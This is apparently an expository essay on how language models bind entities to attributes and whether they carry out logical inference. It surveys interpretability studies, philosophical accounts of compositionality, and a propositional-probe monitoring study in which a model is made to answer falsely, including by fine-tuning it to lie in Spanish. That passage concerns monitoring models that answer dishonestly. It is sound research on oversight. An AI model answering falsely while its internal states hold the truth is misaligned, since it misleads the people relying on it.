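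In their most direct test, they swapped the tags. Nobody can observe **b**₁ and **b**₂ separately, but averaging over 500 samples gives the difference between them, because the contributions of particular names cancel out. Adding **b**₂ − **b**₁ to Alice's activations and subtracting it from Bob's should give each name the other's tag.

| Change to the activations | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
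|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

A model choosing at random between the two cities would have been right about half the time. Scores near zero mean that the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags changes the activations more than swapping one, yet it restores the correct answers, so the answers depend on whether the tags match.

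The larger LLaMA-65B also used the new pairings in a further step of reasoning. It had to work out which colour Elizabeth likes from the country she lives in and a list of what people in various cities like. Swapping one set of tags reduced its accuracy from 73–79 percent to 24–28 percent, and swapping both sets restored it.

The same tags, or binding vectors, work for different topics. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 percent with tags from the original task, 80 percent with tags from sentences about food, 71 percent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and 31 percent with random vectors. They found these tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, LLaMA and Pythia. But in a multiple-choice task, a model called Tulu-13B stored each letter directly with its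 option instead of using a shared tag.

### Reading whole facts from activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding vectors to read complete statements from a model's activations. Their *propositional probe* works in three steps:

1. Separate probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each has one direction for every item on its list, such as Laos. At each token, it reports the item whose direction best matches the activations, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
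2. A binding measure scores how well the tags of two tokens match.
3. For each country, occupation or food, the procedure chooses the name with the best-matching tag and outputs a proposition, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

To construct the binding measure, the researchers took a text about two people and two countries and moved the tags linking each person to a country to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name's activations and one to a country's, would most increase the probability of the right answer. This gave a matrix of second derivatives, whose 50 most important directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to carry the tags. Swapping two people's activations within those 50 dimensions swapped the countries the model assigned to them.

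They tested the method on Tulu-2-13B with texts that gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. They trained the probes only on simple sentences but also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. Each score below is the number of propositions that appear in both the output and the text, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
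|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Some errors are not apparent from the scores. The probes recovered all six propositions and no others from 97 percent of the simple texts, but from only 55 percent of the stories and 26 percent of the Spanish ones.

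When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding measure with one based on random directions, the score on simple sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33, although the separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods were still almost perfect. Identifying every item and guessing whom it belonged to would score about the same. The binding measure was therefore needed to combine the concepts the probes identified into facts.

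The last two rows show that the model's activations can still represent the content of the text accurately when the model answers falsely. This is less surprising for "Always answer the opposite", since a model has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite. The Spanish result is stronger evidence because the text contained no instruction to answer falsely. In a further test with stereotypically male and female occupations, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so some of the bias had affected the binding. These results don't show that the model believes that Alice lives in Laos, since a reader can also keep track of where a novel's characters live without believing the story.

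The probes also do not detect the relation. The procedure outputs "LivesIn" whenever it finds a country, because that is the only relation to a country that appears in these texts. If Alice had been born in Laos and lived in Peru, the procedure could not have distinguished the two facts.

### Order of mention

Tags seem to differ mainly according to the order in which a text mentions things. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts about seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. They recorded a model's activations at the letter of the box in the question and looked for the directions along which those activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order in which the text mentioned the boxes.

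Moving the activations for Box Z along this direction in six equal steps changed the model's answer from coffee to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The answers follow the order of the list, except that they repeat the map and skip the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute such slips to each box occupying a range of positions along the direction instead of a single point.

The direction does not simply record how far into the text a word comes. Adding filler words at the start, such as "I will find out that", pushed every box further into the text but had almost no effect on where the boxes fell on the direction. Feng and Steinhardt's finding that positions could be swapped is also compatible with order mattering, because they moved the activations only after the model had processed the text, when the activations already reflected the order.

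But the order index does not establish that two things are related. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were merely scattered around, with a stone in one place and Box M in another. The order indices of objects and boxes were almost as strongly correlated as before. If the stone and Box M both have the index "second" whether or not the stone is in the box, something else must represent that the stone is in the box.

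### Looking up what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses order indices to answer a question. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, and to answer "unknown" about anything a character could not know. According to their account, Llama-3-70B finds the answer as follows:

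1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the indices for Carla and the cup.
3. The question about Carla and the cup brings copies of the same indices to the last token. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the index of the drink, "second".
4. Attention then uses that index to retrieve the word "coffee".

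Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. It resembles the way a computer program follows a pointer to an address in memory.

To test the last two steps, they ran the model on a second story, in which Carla came first and her cup contained tea. They then copied the state at the last token from this run into the original run. If the state already contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the index "first", the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both questions. Copying the state from any layer between 34 and 52 produced "beer", and copying it from layers after 56 produced "tea". They used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly when no state was copied.

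When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model has to attribute her knowledge to him. Prakash and colleagues found another lookback that connects the observer with the person observed. It probably retrieves Carla's order index, but they couldn't confirm this because their stories had only two characters. These results show how a model represents characters' beliefs, which it could do without believing anything itself.

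Prakash and colleagues suggest that models store information this way because they read a text before knowing what questions will follow, and keeping information retrievable is easier than preparing every possible answer in advance. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a compatible result for texts in which the contents of several boxes change. In probing experiments, Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently represent the overall state of the boxes at the last token. A model can therefore answer questions about many facts without a single state that represents them all.

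### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Order indices become unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed an experiment in which different methods of retrieval would give different answers. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's state at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved the answer.

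| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The place where "pie" occurs | Pie |

A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches back to earlier words, so when the model processes "Tim" it has no information about the tea that comes later. Some step before retrieval therefore has to find Tim and leave a pointer to him. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which the original text never mentions. Copying the state then did not make the model answer "cod", but copying the state from the next layer, after retrieval, did.

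When the list had 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for much of this shortfall. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks and two of the models on all ten tasks.

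They also wrote a formula that predicts the probability of each answer by adding the contributions of the three mechanisms, with the positional one spread over neighbouring groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions for Gemma had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. A formula with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, worse than giving every answer the same probability. Adding filler text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

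The lexical mechanism matters to the philosophical dispute because it uses Ann's name itself, and not only the name's position in the list. This is closer to having a representation of Ann that the model can reuse in different facts than tracking positions in the text would be.

### A grid of entities and relations

A single index per person cannot distinguish where someone was born from where they live. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that models use a second index for the relation. In a shortened version of one of their examples, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city then has a position in a grid:

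| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity 1: Sean** | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| **Entity 2: Jose** | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

Dai and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B using texts with three entities and four relations, and therefore 12 attributes. The texts covered five subjects, such as cities, jobs and products. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short narratives, 1,000 for each subject.

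To find the grid in Llama, the researchers recorded the activation vector **h** at each attribute, such as "Berlin", in layer 15 and labelled each vector with the attribute's two indices. They then used a statistical method called partial least squares to find the directions in activation space that varied most closely with the labels. These directions form a matrix *W*, and the product *W***h** gives the vector's position in a space of only a few dimensions. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions produced a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

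To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues intervened on it. They asked questions by analogy, such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" This question leaves out the relation, living in a place, so the model has to infer it from the example. On their account, the model takes the relation index 2 from Perm and the entity index 2 from Jose, combines them into (2, 2), and finds Berlin.

One intervention moved the activations at an attribute in the text to different points on the plane. If **s** is the desired movement on the plane, the new activation vector is

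**h**\* = **h** + α*W*ᵀ**s**,

where *W*ᵀ converts the movement back into a change in activation space and α sets its size. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activations were in Berlin's own cell, and it decreased smoothly as they moved away.

Another intervention changed the question instead of the text. The question "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?" points to (2, 1), or Austin. Raising the relation index at "Phoenix" by one changes the target to (2, 2), so Austin's score should fall and Berlin's should rise. Dai and colleagues found this pattern in all five subjects. Changing the entity index at the person's name, or either index at the last token, gave similar results. As a control, they disturbed the activations in random directions, which had little or no effect on accuracy, whereas disturbances within the grid reduced it sharply.

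The grid reflects more than word order. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third entities but kept the original numbering, a matrix learned from the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the originals, with an *R*² of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect). Attributes that followed similar phrases, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", also had similar positions, so the relation axis partly reflects meaning.

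It is less clear whether all subjects share one grid. A matrix learned from texts about one subject often failed on another. It worked better after Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. But they define this shift separately for each cell, and aligning each cell's average will improve the fit whether or not the subjects share a grid.

Two indices are enough to avoid the ambiguity about John, Mary, Bill and Sally that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in sets of features, because Mary's cell would show both who loves her and that the relation is love. But Dai and colleagues say they did not investigate how a model assigns indices when an entity becomes an attribute, as Mary does between "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary", so their study does not cover the most familiar test of systematicity.

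### Binding in images

Models that take images as well as text also use order. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied five such models. In each, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens and a language model processes them. In one test, they showed a model three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They then took the state at the last token from a second run, with different colours and a different question, and copied it into the original run. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the state from layers 20 to 22 made the model give the colour in the original image at the position of the second run's answer. Copying it from later layers made the model give the second run's answer itself. As in Prakash's stories, the model first identifies a position and then retrieves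 what is there.

The position information comes mostly from the vision encoder and extends beyond the squares. Cui and colleagues trained probes to tell from a square's tokens whether it was first, second or third, and the probes also worked on the background around each square. The language model adds its own order information at the objects' tokens, but this matters mainly when the encoder's information is damaged or missing. Strengthening the encoder's position information across the whole image corrected up to 55 percent of the models' mistakes about spatial relations in natural photographs. A model can therefore bind an object to its position without keeping the position in that object's representation, which makes it harder to say which part of the state represents the object as being on the left.

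### What a binding index represents

The same binding index can mark Mary in one text and a chair in the next, so it works more like a grammatical marker than a name. If models have a constituent for Mary, it has to be the part that carries her identity, **f**(Mary) in Feng and Steinhardt's notation. Their experiments support treating this part as a separate unit, since they could replace either an item or its index without disturbing the other. This comes close to the role–filler independence that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count among the marks of a language of thought.

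The evidence also covers only facts that the model has just read. In these tasks, the prompt contains all the information about who lives where, so the tags have to be in the activations. This evidence does not explain how a model stores in its weights that Paris is in France, and the reversal curse suggests that stored facts may be harder to use in both directions.

Most of the texts were also short and artificial, with clear pairs of people and places. Gur-Arieh's longer lists changed the account of how retrieval works, and ordinary prose might change it again. Dai and colleagues looked for their grid in a standard collection of real documents and could identify it when the passages resembled their training examples. The studies used open models from 2023 to 2025, which newer models have overtaken.

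### A third option or an implementation

The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks that modern networks escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, in which a network either lacks constituents or merely implements a classical system. In *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), he distinguishes representations that contain their parts from representations that a function produces from those parts, much as van Gelder did. He argues that transformers learn such functions and approximate variable binding by routing information through parts of their activation space that serve as memory. He concludes that compositionality does not require constituent structure.

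In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Millière instead says that networks do have representations with constituent structure and compute over them in ways that do not depend on their content. In this version, the networks are non-classical because they use attention to combine vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", whereas a classical system would join discrete symbols. The binding experiments fit this version better, because they found separable parts for items and tags.

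A classicist can reply that these experiments describe an implementation of a classical symbol system. Having matching tags could be the physical relation that Fodor and Pylyshyn required between the parts of a symbol. The state at "Alice" and the state at "Laos" are both present whenever the model represents that Alice lives in Laos, and retrieval works the same way for any names. In this respect the models are closer to a conventional computer than Smolensky's networks were, since his fully distributed representations mixed all the fillers together. Pointers and addresses are also standard in computer memory.

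Millière's best evidence is that the binding is fuzzy. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses two tags if they are too similar. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept all three mechanisms in their formula but made the positional one exact, the formula's similarity to the model's probabilities fell from 0.95 to about 0.85. Positions on Dai's relation axis vary with meaning, unlike a symbol's address in a computer's memory.

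The models' errors are most common in the middle of a list, where they tend to give a neighbouring item instead of the right one. A classicist can treat these errors as noise in the hardware, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed people's trouble with embedded clauses on short-term memory, but an account in terms of vectors predicts the pattern and one in terms of exact symbols does not. For short texts, though, the symbolic description predicts nearly every answer, so the models are at least approximately classical when they retrieve facts from a prompt. Whether that counts as implementing a classical system depends on how exact an implementation has to be. People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so a standard strict enough to exclude these models might exclude human minds as well.

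## Logical inference inside neural networks, 2018 to 2026

A language model that has tagged Alice and Laos as belonging together can answer questions about where she lives. To reason about her, it has to combine this fact with others. If the text also includes the sentence "If Alice lives in Laos, she pays tax there", a reader can conclude that she pays tax in Laos. Logicians call this inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" *modus ponens*. Almost any network can be trained to give the right conclusion for one particular P and Q, so a correct answer does not show that the network reasons. Philosophers disagree about what else reasoning requires, particularly whether the premises need reusable parts.

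### Three accounts of inference

In *Inferential Transitions* (2018), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a *bare inferential transition*, which they regard as the core of inference. A step from state A to state B qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B have a sentence-like format, with constituents.
2. The system's architecture includes a rule such that A fits the "if" part of the rule and B fits the "then" part, because of how their constituents are arranged.
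3. No intervening factor is responsible for the step.

The thinker need not be aware of the step or have any belief about the rule. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that the rule cannot always be a further premise, because the thinker would then need another rule for using that premise, and so on without end.

Modus ponens is the model case of logical inference. Someone who thinks that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet, will normally come to think that the streets are wet, and would do the same with any other pair of thoughts of this form. Merely associating rain with wet streets is not logical inference. Neither is a built-in routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", because it follows a rule that works only for rain and streets, not a logical one.

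Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a test for distinguishing inference from association. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one they have seen was part of a prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association does not respond to such evidence and weakens only when the person repeatedly encounters one of the associated things without the other.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from content-independent steps in a computation, without mentioning sentences. A step is *content-specific* if it leads to true or probably true results only because of the particular contents involved. For example, a person may be disposed to go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", which has no bearing on how they should reason about parrots. A step is *content-independent*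 if the same procedure is right whatever the inputs are about. A system that uses such a procedure to conclude "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" should also conclude "Oleg is skittish" from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat". Modus ponens is content-independent if a single procedure covers every P and Q, and content-specific if the system has learned each case separately.

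Shea argues that this distinction is independent of whether representations have constituent parts. A network can extract separate objects from an image and then respond to each combination in its own way, which is content-specific processing of structured representations. A system that stores its past experiences as unstructured vectors can measure the similarity of any two of them using the same calculation, even though the vectors need not have constituents.

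The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives the least demanding account of inference. Millière and Buckner describe it as a "lower bound", meant to include animals that have no language. On this account, a creature can infer by comparing its situation with a mental map or with remembered cases, guided by rules of thumb that work well in its environment. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) likewise rejects a sharp division between association and inference and proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious reasoning in words.

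| | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Shea | Buckner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule leads from any "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" | Inference | Content-independent | Inference |
| A fixed routine leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" | Not inference | Content-specific | Not inference if it only replays a learned response |
| An animal expects wet streets because the scene resembles earlier rainy ones | Not inference | Content-independent if the animal compares any two scenes in the same way | Inference |

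The three accounts therefore disagree about whether reasoning requires constituents. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define reasoning so that it does. They acknowledge that they presuppose structured representations, and hope that the success of their account will support this assumption. Buckner's animal reasons without sentence-like premises, but its method does not guarantee a true conclusion when the premises are true. Resemblance to past cases also would not help it reason from an unfamiliar claim, such as that the moon turns green whenever it rains. The dispute about constituents is therefore strongest over inferences that are both valid and content-independent.

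### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to letters. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" and end by asking for the value of w. The model has to work out that w is 2. If one reads the lines as statements of identity, this inference is valid, and the same steps work for any letters and numbers.

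Each program had 16 assignments and a question. The answer was one to four steps away from the letter in the question, and other lines formed chains that led elsewhere. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it learned from 450,000 programs in three stages:

- **Up to step 800**, it learned that the answer was always a number, but not which one. It was right about 12 percent of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.
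- **From step 1,200 to step 14,000**, it was right 56 percent of the time, mostly by giving the number on the first or second line. When the answer was on the first line, its accuracy rose above 90 percent.
- **From step 34,000 to step 105,400**, its accuracy rose to 99 percent and eventually passed 99.9 percent on new programs, whatever the length of the chain.

The shortcut in the middle stage worked because the long chains that the researchers favoured often began on the first line, which always assigns a number since there is no earlier letter to refer to. The final accuracy cannot come from memorising whole programs, because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose the letters on the left of the 16 assignments alone.

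Wu and colleagues studied how the trained model worked by running it again with a different number at the start of a chain, say 7 instead of 2, and copying activations from that run into the original run, one place at a time. If copying the activations at one place made the model answer 7, the value must have passed through that place. In most programs, the value passed along the chain from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, and then to the letter in the question. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the model used the same operation for both.

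The model still used the shortcut in chains of two or more steps whose answer was on the first line. In these chains, the value went straight to the end of the program after the first layer. The model used the general method when the shortcut would have failed, so its correct answers alone were not enough to tell which method it was using.

Wu and colleagues also identified 10 directions in activation space that carried the number on a line and 26 that carried the letter. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the letter directions did so 87 percent of the time. The model therefore had reusable, separately replaceable parts and a procedure that applied to them in general, although nobody had built either into it.

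Millière and Buckner call the general method a clear case of content-independent computation and describe the earlier shortcuts as bound to content. The second description seems wrong, because copying whatever number is on the first line works the same way for every number. The shortcut's flaw is that it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A logical procedure must preserve truth as well as treat all contents alike, which is why Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require a logical rule.

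Whether the general method counts as a bare inferential transition is less clear. Millière and Buckner leave this open because it depends on whether the model's representations are sentence-like and whether its operations are as robust as a built-in rule. The experiment did not test robustness very far. Wu and colleagues write that the model can follow chains to any depth, but their programs had at most four steps, and in four-step programs the researchers lost track of the value partway along the chain. Since each step takes at least part of a layer, a 12-layer network must fail at some length. A classical machine also fails when it runs out of memory, but you can add memory without changing its program, whereas a transformer with more layers must be trained to use them.

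### Rules learned from examples

The model in that study had only one procedure to learn. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a task in which the rule is new each time. For instance, the model might have to translate "B S A" from examples in which A is red, B is blue, C is green, D is pink, and "C S D" is pink green. The last example shows that S swaps the two colours, so the correct answer is red blue.

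Their transformer had two layers for reading the examples and two for writing the answer. After training on 10,000 sets of examples, it was 98 percent accurate on 2,000 new ones. Tang and colleagues traced the calculation from one attention head to the next. In this example, it would go as follows:

1. The model tags the symbols in the examples with their places in the question. B gets the tag "first" and A gets "third".
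2. It passes these tags on to the symbols' colours, so that blue has the tag "first" and red has "third".
3. It tags the colours in "pink green" with the places of their symbols in "C S D". Pink comes from D and gets "third", and green comes from C and gets "first".
4. To write the answer, it reads the first of these tags, "third".
5. It looks for the colour with the tag "third" from step 2, and writes "red". It then repeats the last two steps with "first" and writes "blue".

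The tag "third" works like a variable in algebra, since it can stand for any symbol in that place. When the researchers disabled the heads responsible for step 1, the later steps no longer contained information about places. They also report that editing activations in line with this account changed the model's answers as they predicted.

The new sets of examples were less new than one might infer from the score, because individual colour assignments and functions could have occurred in training, though never in the same combination. No answer had more than five colours. The study explains how a small transformer can recombine parts systematically within that range, but does not show that the network could handle a function with a longer output. Lake and Baroni's related network failed at this.

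Similar mechanisms occur in a model that learned from ordinary text. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B infers abstract rules from examples. In the pattern "la pi la, mo ku mo, ti ba", for instance, the next syllable should be "ti". According to the paper, attention heads in the early layers replace the syllables with variables based on how the syllables are related, so that each group begins X Y. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables and predict X. Heads in the later layers retrieve the syllable that X stands for in the current group.

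Yang and colleagues' result shows that a network can acquire variables by learning to predict text, without special training on symbolic puzzles. They also infer that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms like the ones they found, but a study of one model and one kind of reasoning cannot establish this, since the model might use quite different methods for other kinds.

### Logic and world knowledge

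In ordinary text, a model can also find the right conclusion by choosing a believable one, because most conclusions that people write down are believable. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is tempting because its conclusion is true. But it is invalid, since replacing "roses" with "cows" keeps the premises true and makes the conclusion false. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people accept invalid arguments more often when they find the conclusion believable.

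The best-known example of such a *content effect* is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choices are E and 7, but most people overlook the 7. They do much better on a problem with the same logical form, in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and they must choose whom to check among a beer drinker, a cola drinker, an adult and a child.

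Andrew Lampinen and others found in 2024 that the content of a problem affects language models' reasoning in the same ways it affects people's. According to Millière and Buckner, the models did better at syllogisms, Wason's task and judgements about what follows from a sentence when the content agreed with the logic, and made mistakes like people's when the two conflicted. They were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

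People and models could make these mistakes and still have content-independent rules. Shea argues that people use the same concepts in computations that follow such rules and in computations that don't. Someone can infer "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog", or by applying the general premise that dogs bark. The two routes can give conflicting answers.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite evidence that the logical route is fast and hard to disturb for modus ponens. In a 2011 study, people read arguments of this form and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They judged logic more quickly and accurately than believability. When a valid argument had an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, people found it harder to judge believability, but their judgements about logic were barely affected. Inferential coherence, the tendency to treat logically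 similar inferences alike, may therefore hold for modus ponens even if it fails for syllogisms and the Wason selection task.

Another experiment suggests that people apply modus ponens without being aware of it. Participants read a sentence of the form "if P then Q" and then saw P for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made Q easier to process. When they briefly saw Q instead, P did not become easier to process. A mere association between P and Q should have worked in both directions. The same test would be less informative about a language model, because the reversal curse shows that a model can learn an association in one direction without learning it in the other.

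Researchers can look for the two routes directly inside a model. Millière and Buckner report that Kim and others (2025) found a circuit for solving syllogisms that did not depend on their subject matter. World knowledge from other parts of the model could override this circuit, particularly when the model would otherwise treat the valid conclusion as false. This evidence suggests that the model can process logical form, but that its answers do not always reflect it.

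Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account leaves it unclear whether this model has the rule. They hold that a system can have a rule even if it follows the rule only a small percentage of the time, as long as the failures are performance errors, such as those caused by interference from another system. But they also say that no belief or desire can block a rule that is part of the architecture. If the model's world knowledge is only a set of associations, the model has the rule and sometimes fails to apply it. If a belief that the conclusion is false blocks the step, the rule is not part of the model's architecture. The same question arises about people who reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so the difficulty is in the definition as well as the model.

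A model can also combine stored facts without following a logical rule. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one.

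The representation of Texas is a good candidate for a reusable part, because other states can take its place in the model's next step. But the step from Texas to Austin is content-specific: it is correct only because Austin is the capital of Texas, and the model must have learned the capital of California separately. This example supports Shea's point that representations can have reusable parts even when the steps between them are not logical.

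### Programs compiled into networks

Other researchers start with a symbolic program and calculate the weights that would make a transformer run it. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, describe two such systems. The older one combines RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer, with a compiler called Tracr. A RASP program for reversing a word needs only two layers with one attention head each. Given "abcde", whose letters have the positions 0 to 4, it works like this:

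1. In the first layer, every position attends equally to all five letters and averages a number that is 1 at the first letter and 0 at the others. The average is 1/5, so the length of the word is 5.
2. Each position subtracts its own number and 1 from the length, which gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.
3. In the second layer, each position copies the letter at the position it has just calculated. The result is "edcba".

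This procedure works for any string of letters in the network's vocabulary, up to a maximum length that the programmer sets. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own set of directions in activation space, at right angles to the other variables' directions, so the variables don't interfere with each other.

Smolensky and colleagues' system uses condition-action rules, like many classical models of thinking. At every position in the text, the network stores several separate pieces of information, such as a symbol, its place and the part of the structure it belongs to. A rule can check several of these at once and change one of them. The system goes further than Smolensky's 1990 tensor products by turning whole programs into transformer weights, as well as representing the structures those programs work on.

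Compiled networks prove that transformers can run symbolic programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied this, and a compiled network has classical structure only because a programmer put it there. Compiled networks are also not evidence that training would find the same solution. Wu's model learned a general procedure but kept its shortcut, which no programmer would have included. The researchers had to search for the directions that carried the model's letters and numbers, whereas the Tracr compiler assigns them in advance.

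Tracr's networks also show that a network can follow rules and still use lookup tables. When a step in a program turns one category into another, Tracr often implements it as a small table inside the network. The program is still general because the tables cover only elementary steps, which it can combine in new ways. Finding a table in a trained network therefore does not prove that the network lacks rules.

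### What imitation could achieve

A system could handle modus ponens case by case, using a table of whole inferences with an entry for each conditional. For 1,000 statements, the table would need 999,000 entries to cover every conditional whose two parts differ. The system could then be right every time, but adding one statement would create 2,000 more conditionals with no entries in the table. A system with a general rule could apply it to all 2,000 as soon as it could represent the new statement.

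A few heuristics can do nearly as well as a lookup table with far less storage. A model that always repeats whatever follows the word "then" will get every example of modus ponens right, including examples about things it has never encountered. To detect this heuristic, a researcher has to include premises that don't support the conclusion, such as "if P then Q" and "not P", for which the model would still answer Q. A convincing test therefore has to vary the form of the arguments as well as their content, because new content alone would expose a lookup table but not this heuristic.

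Larger collections of heuristics are harder to expose. Millière and Buckner discuss a transformer that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello from records of games. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed its representation of a square, it predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later studies suggested that the network relied on many local rules, some of them conflicting, whose combined output was usually right, rather than on the single consistent model of the game that the earlier results seemed to show. Such a system should be most likely to fail in unusual positions, where few of its rules apply or where they disagree.

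None of the networks in these studies is a clear case of valid, content-independent inference without reusable parts. Wu's and Tang's networks both reused parts, and Yang's results suggest the same of Llama-3-70B. Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network draws a valid inference without parts, but only for A and B. The strongest candidate is still Chalmers's network for turning active sentences into passives, since an active sentence entails its passive. But nobody has found out whether its compressed codes contained stable components for the names.

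The recent evidence may also be one-sided. Wu and Tang chose tasks that reward recombination, and their methods work best when a mechanism divides into parts that researchers can name and swap. If a network reasoned in some other way, researchers using these methods might see only many small effects that are hard to separate, and they would be less likely to publish an account of it.

A system that can apply modus ponens to any conditional, including one it has only just learned, needs compositional representations, but not necessarily sentence-like ones. To infer Q from "if P then Q" and P, the system has to get Q from its representation of the conditional and check that the other premise matches P. It can do this for newly learned statements only if its representation of the conditional depends on P and Q in a regular way that it can use. This is functional compositionality in van Gelder's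 sense, which does not require P and Q to be present as separate tokens.

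## Reasoning written out as text, 2022 to 2026

A language model can write P and Q down instead of keeping them in its activations. In 2022, Jason Wei and others popularised prompts that get a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*. Companies have since trained models to write long traces, usually by rewarding correct final answers without checking the steps.

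Written text has literal constituents. The word "Mary" is present whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is, and the same word appears in "Mary loves John". Fodor and McLaughlin required this of representations, and text meets the requirement whatever the model's activations are like. A classical system also needs processes that respond to this structure, and the text alone does not show that a model has them.

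### How the loop works

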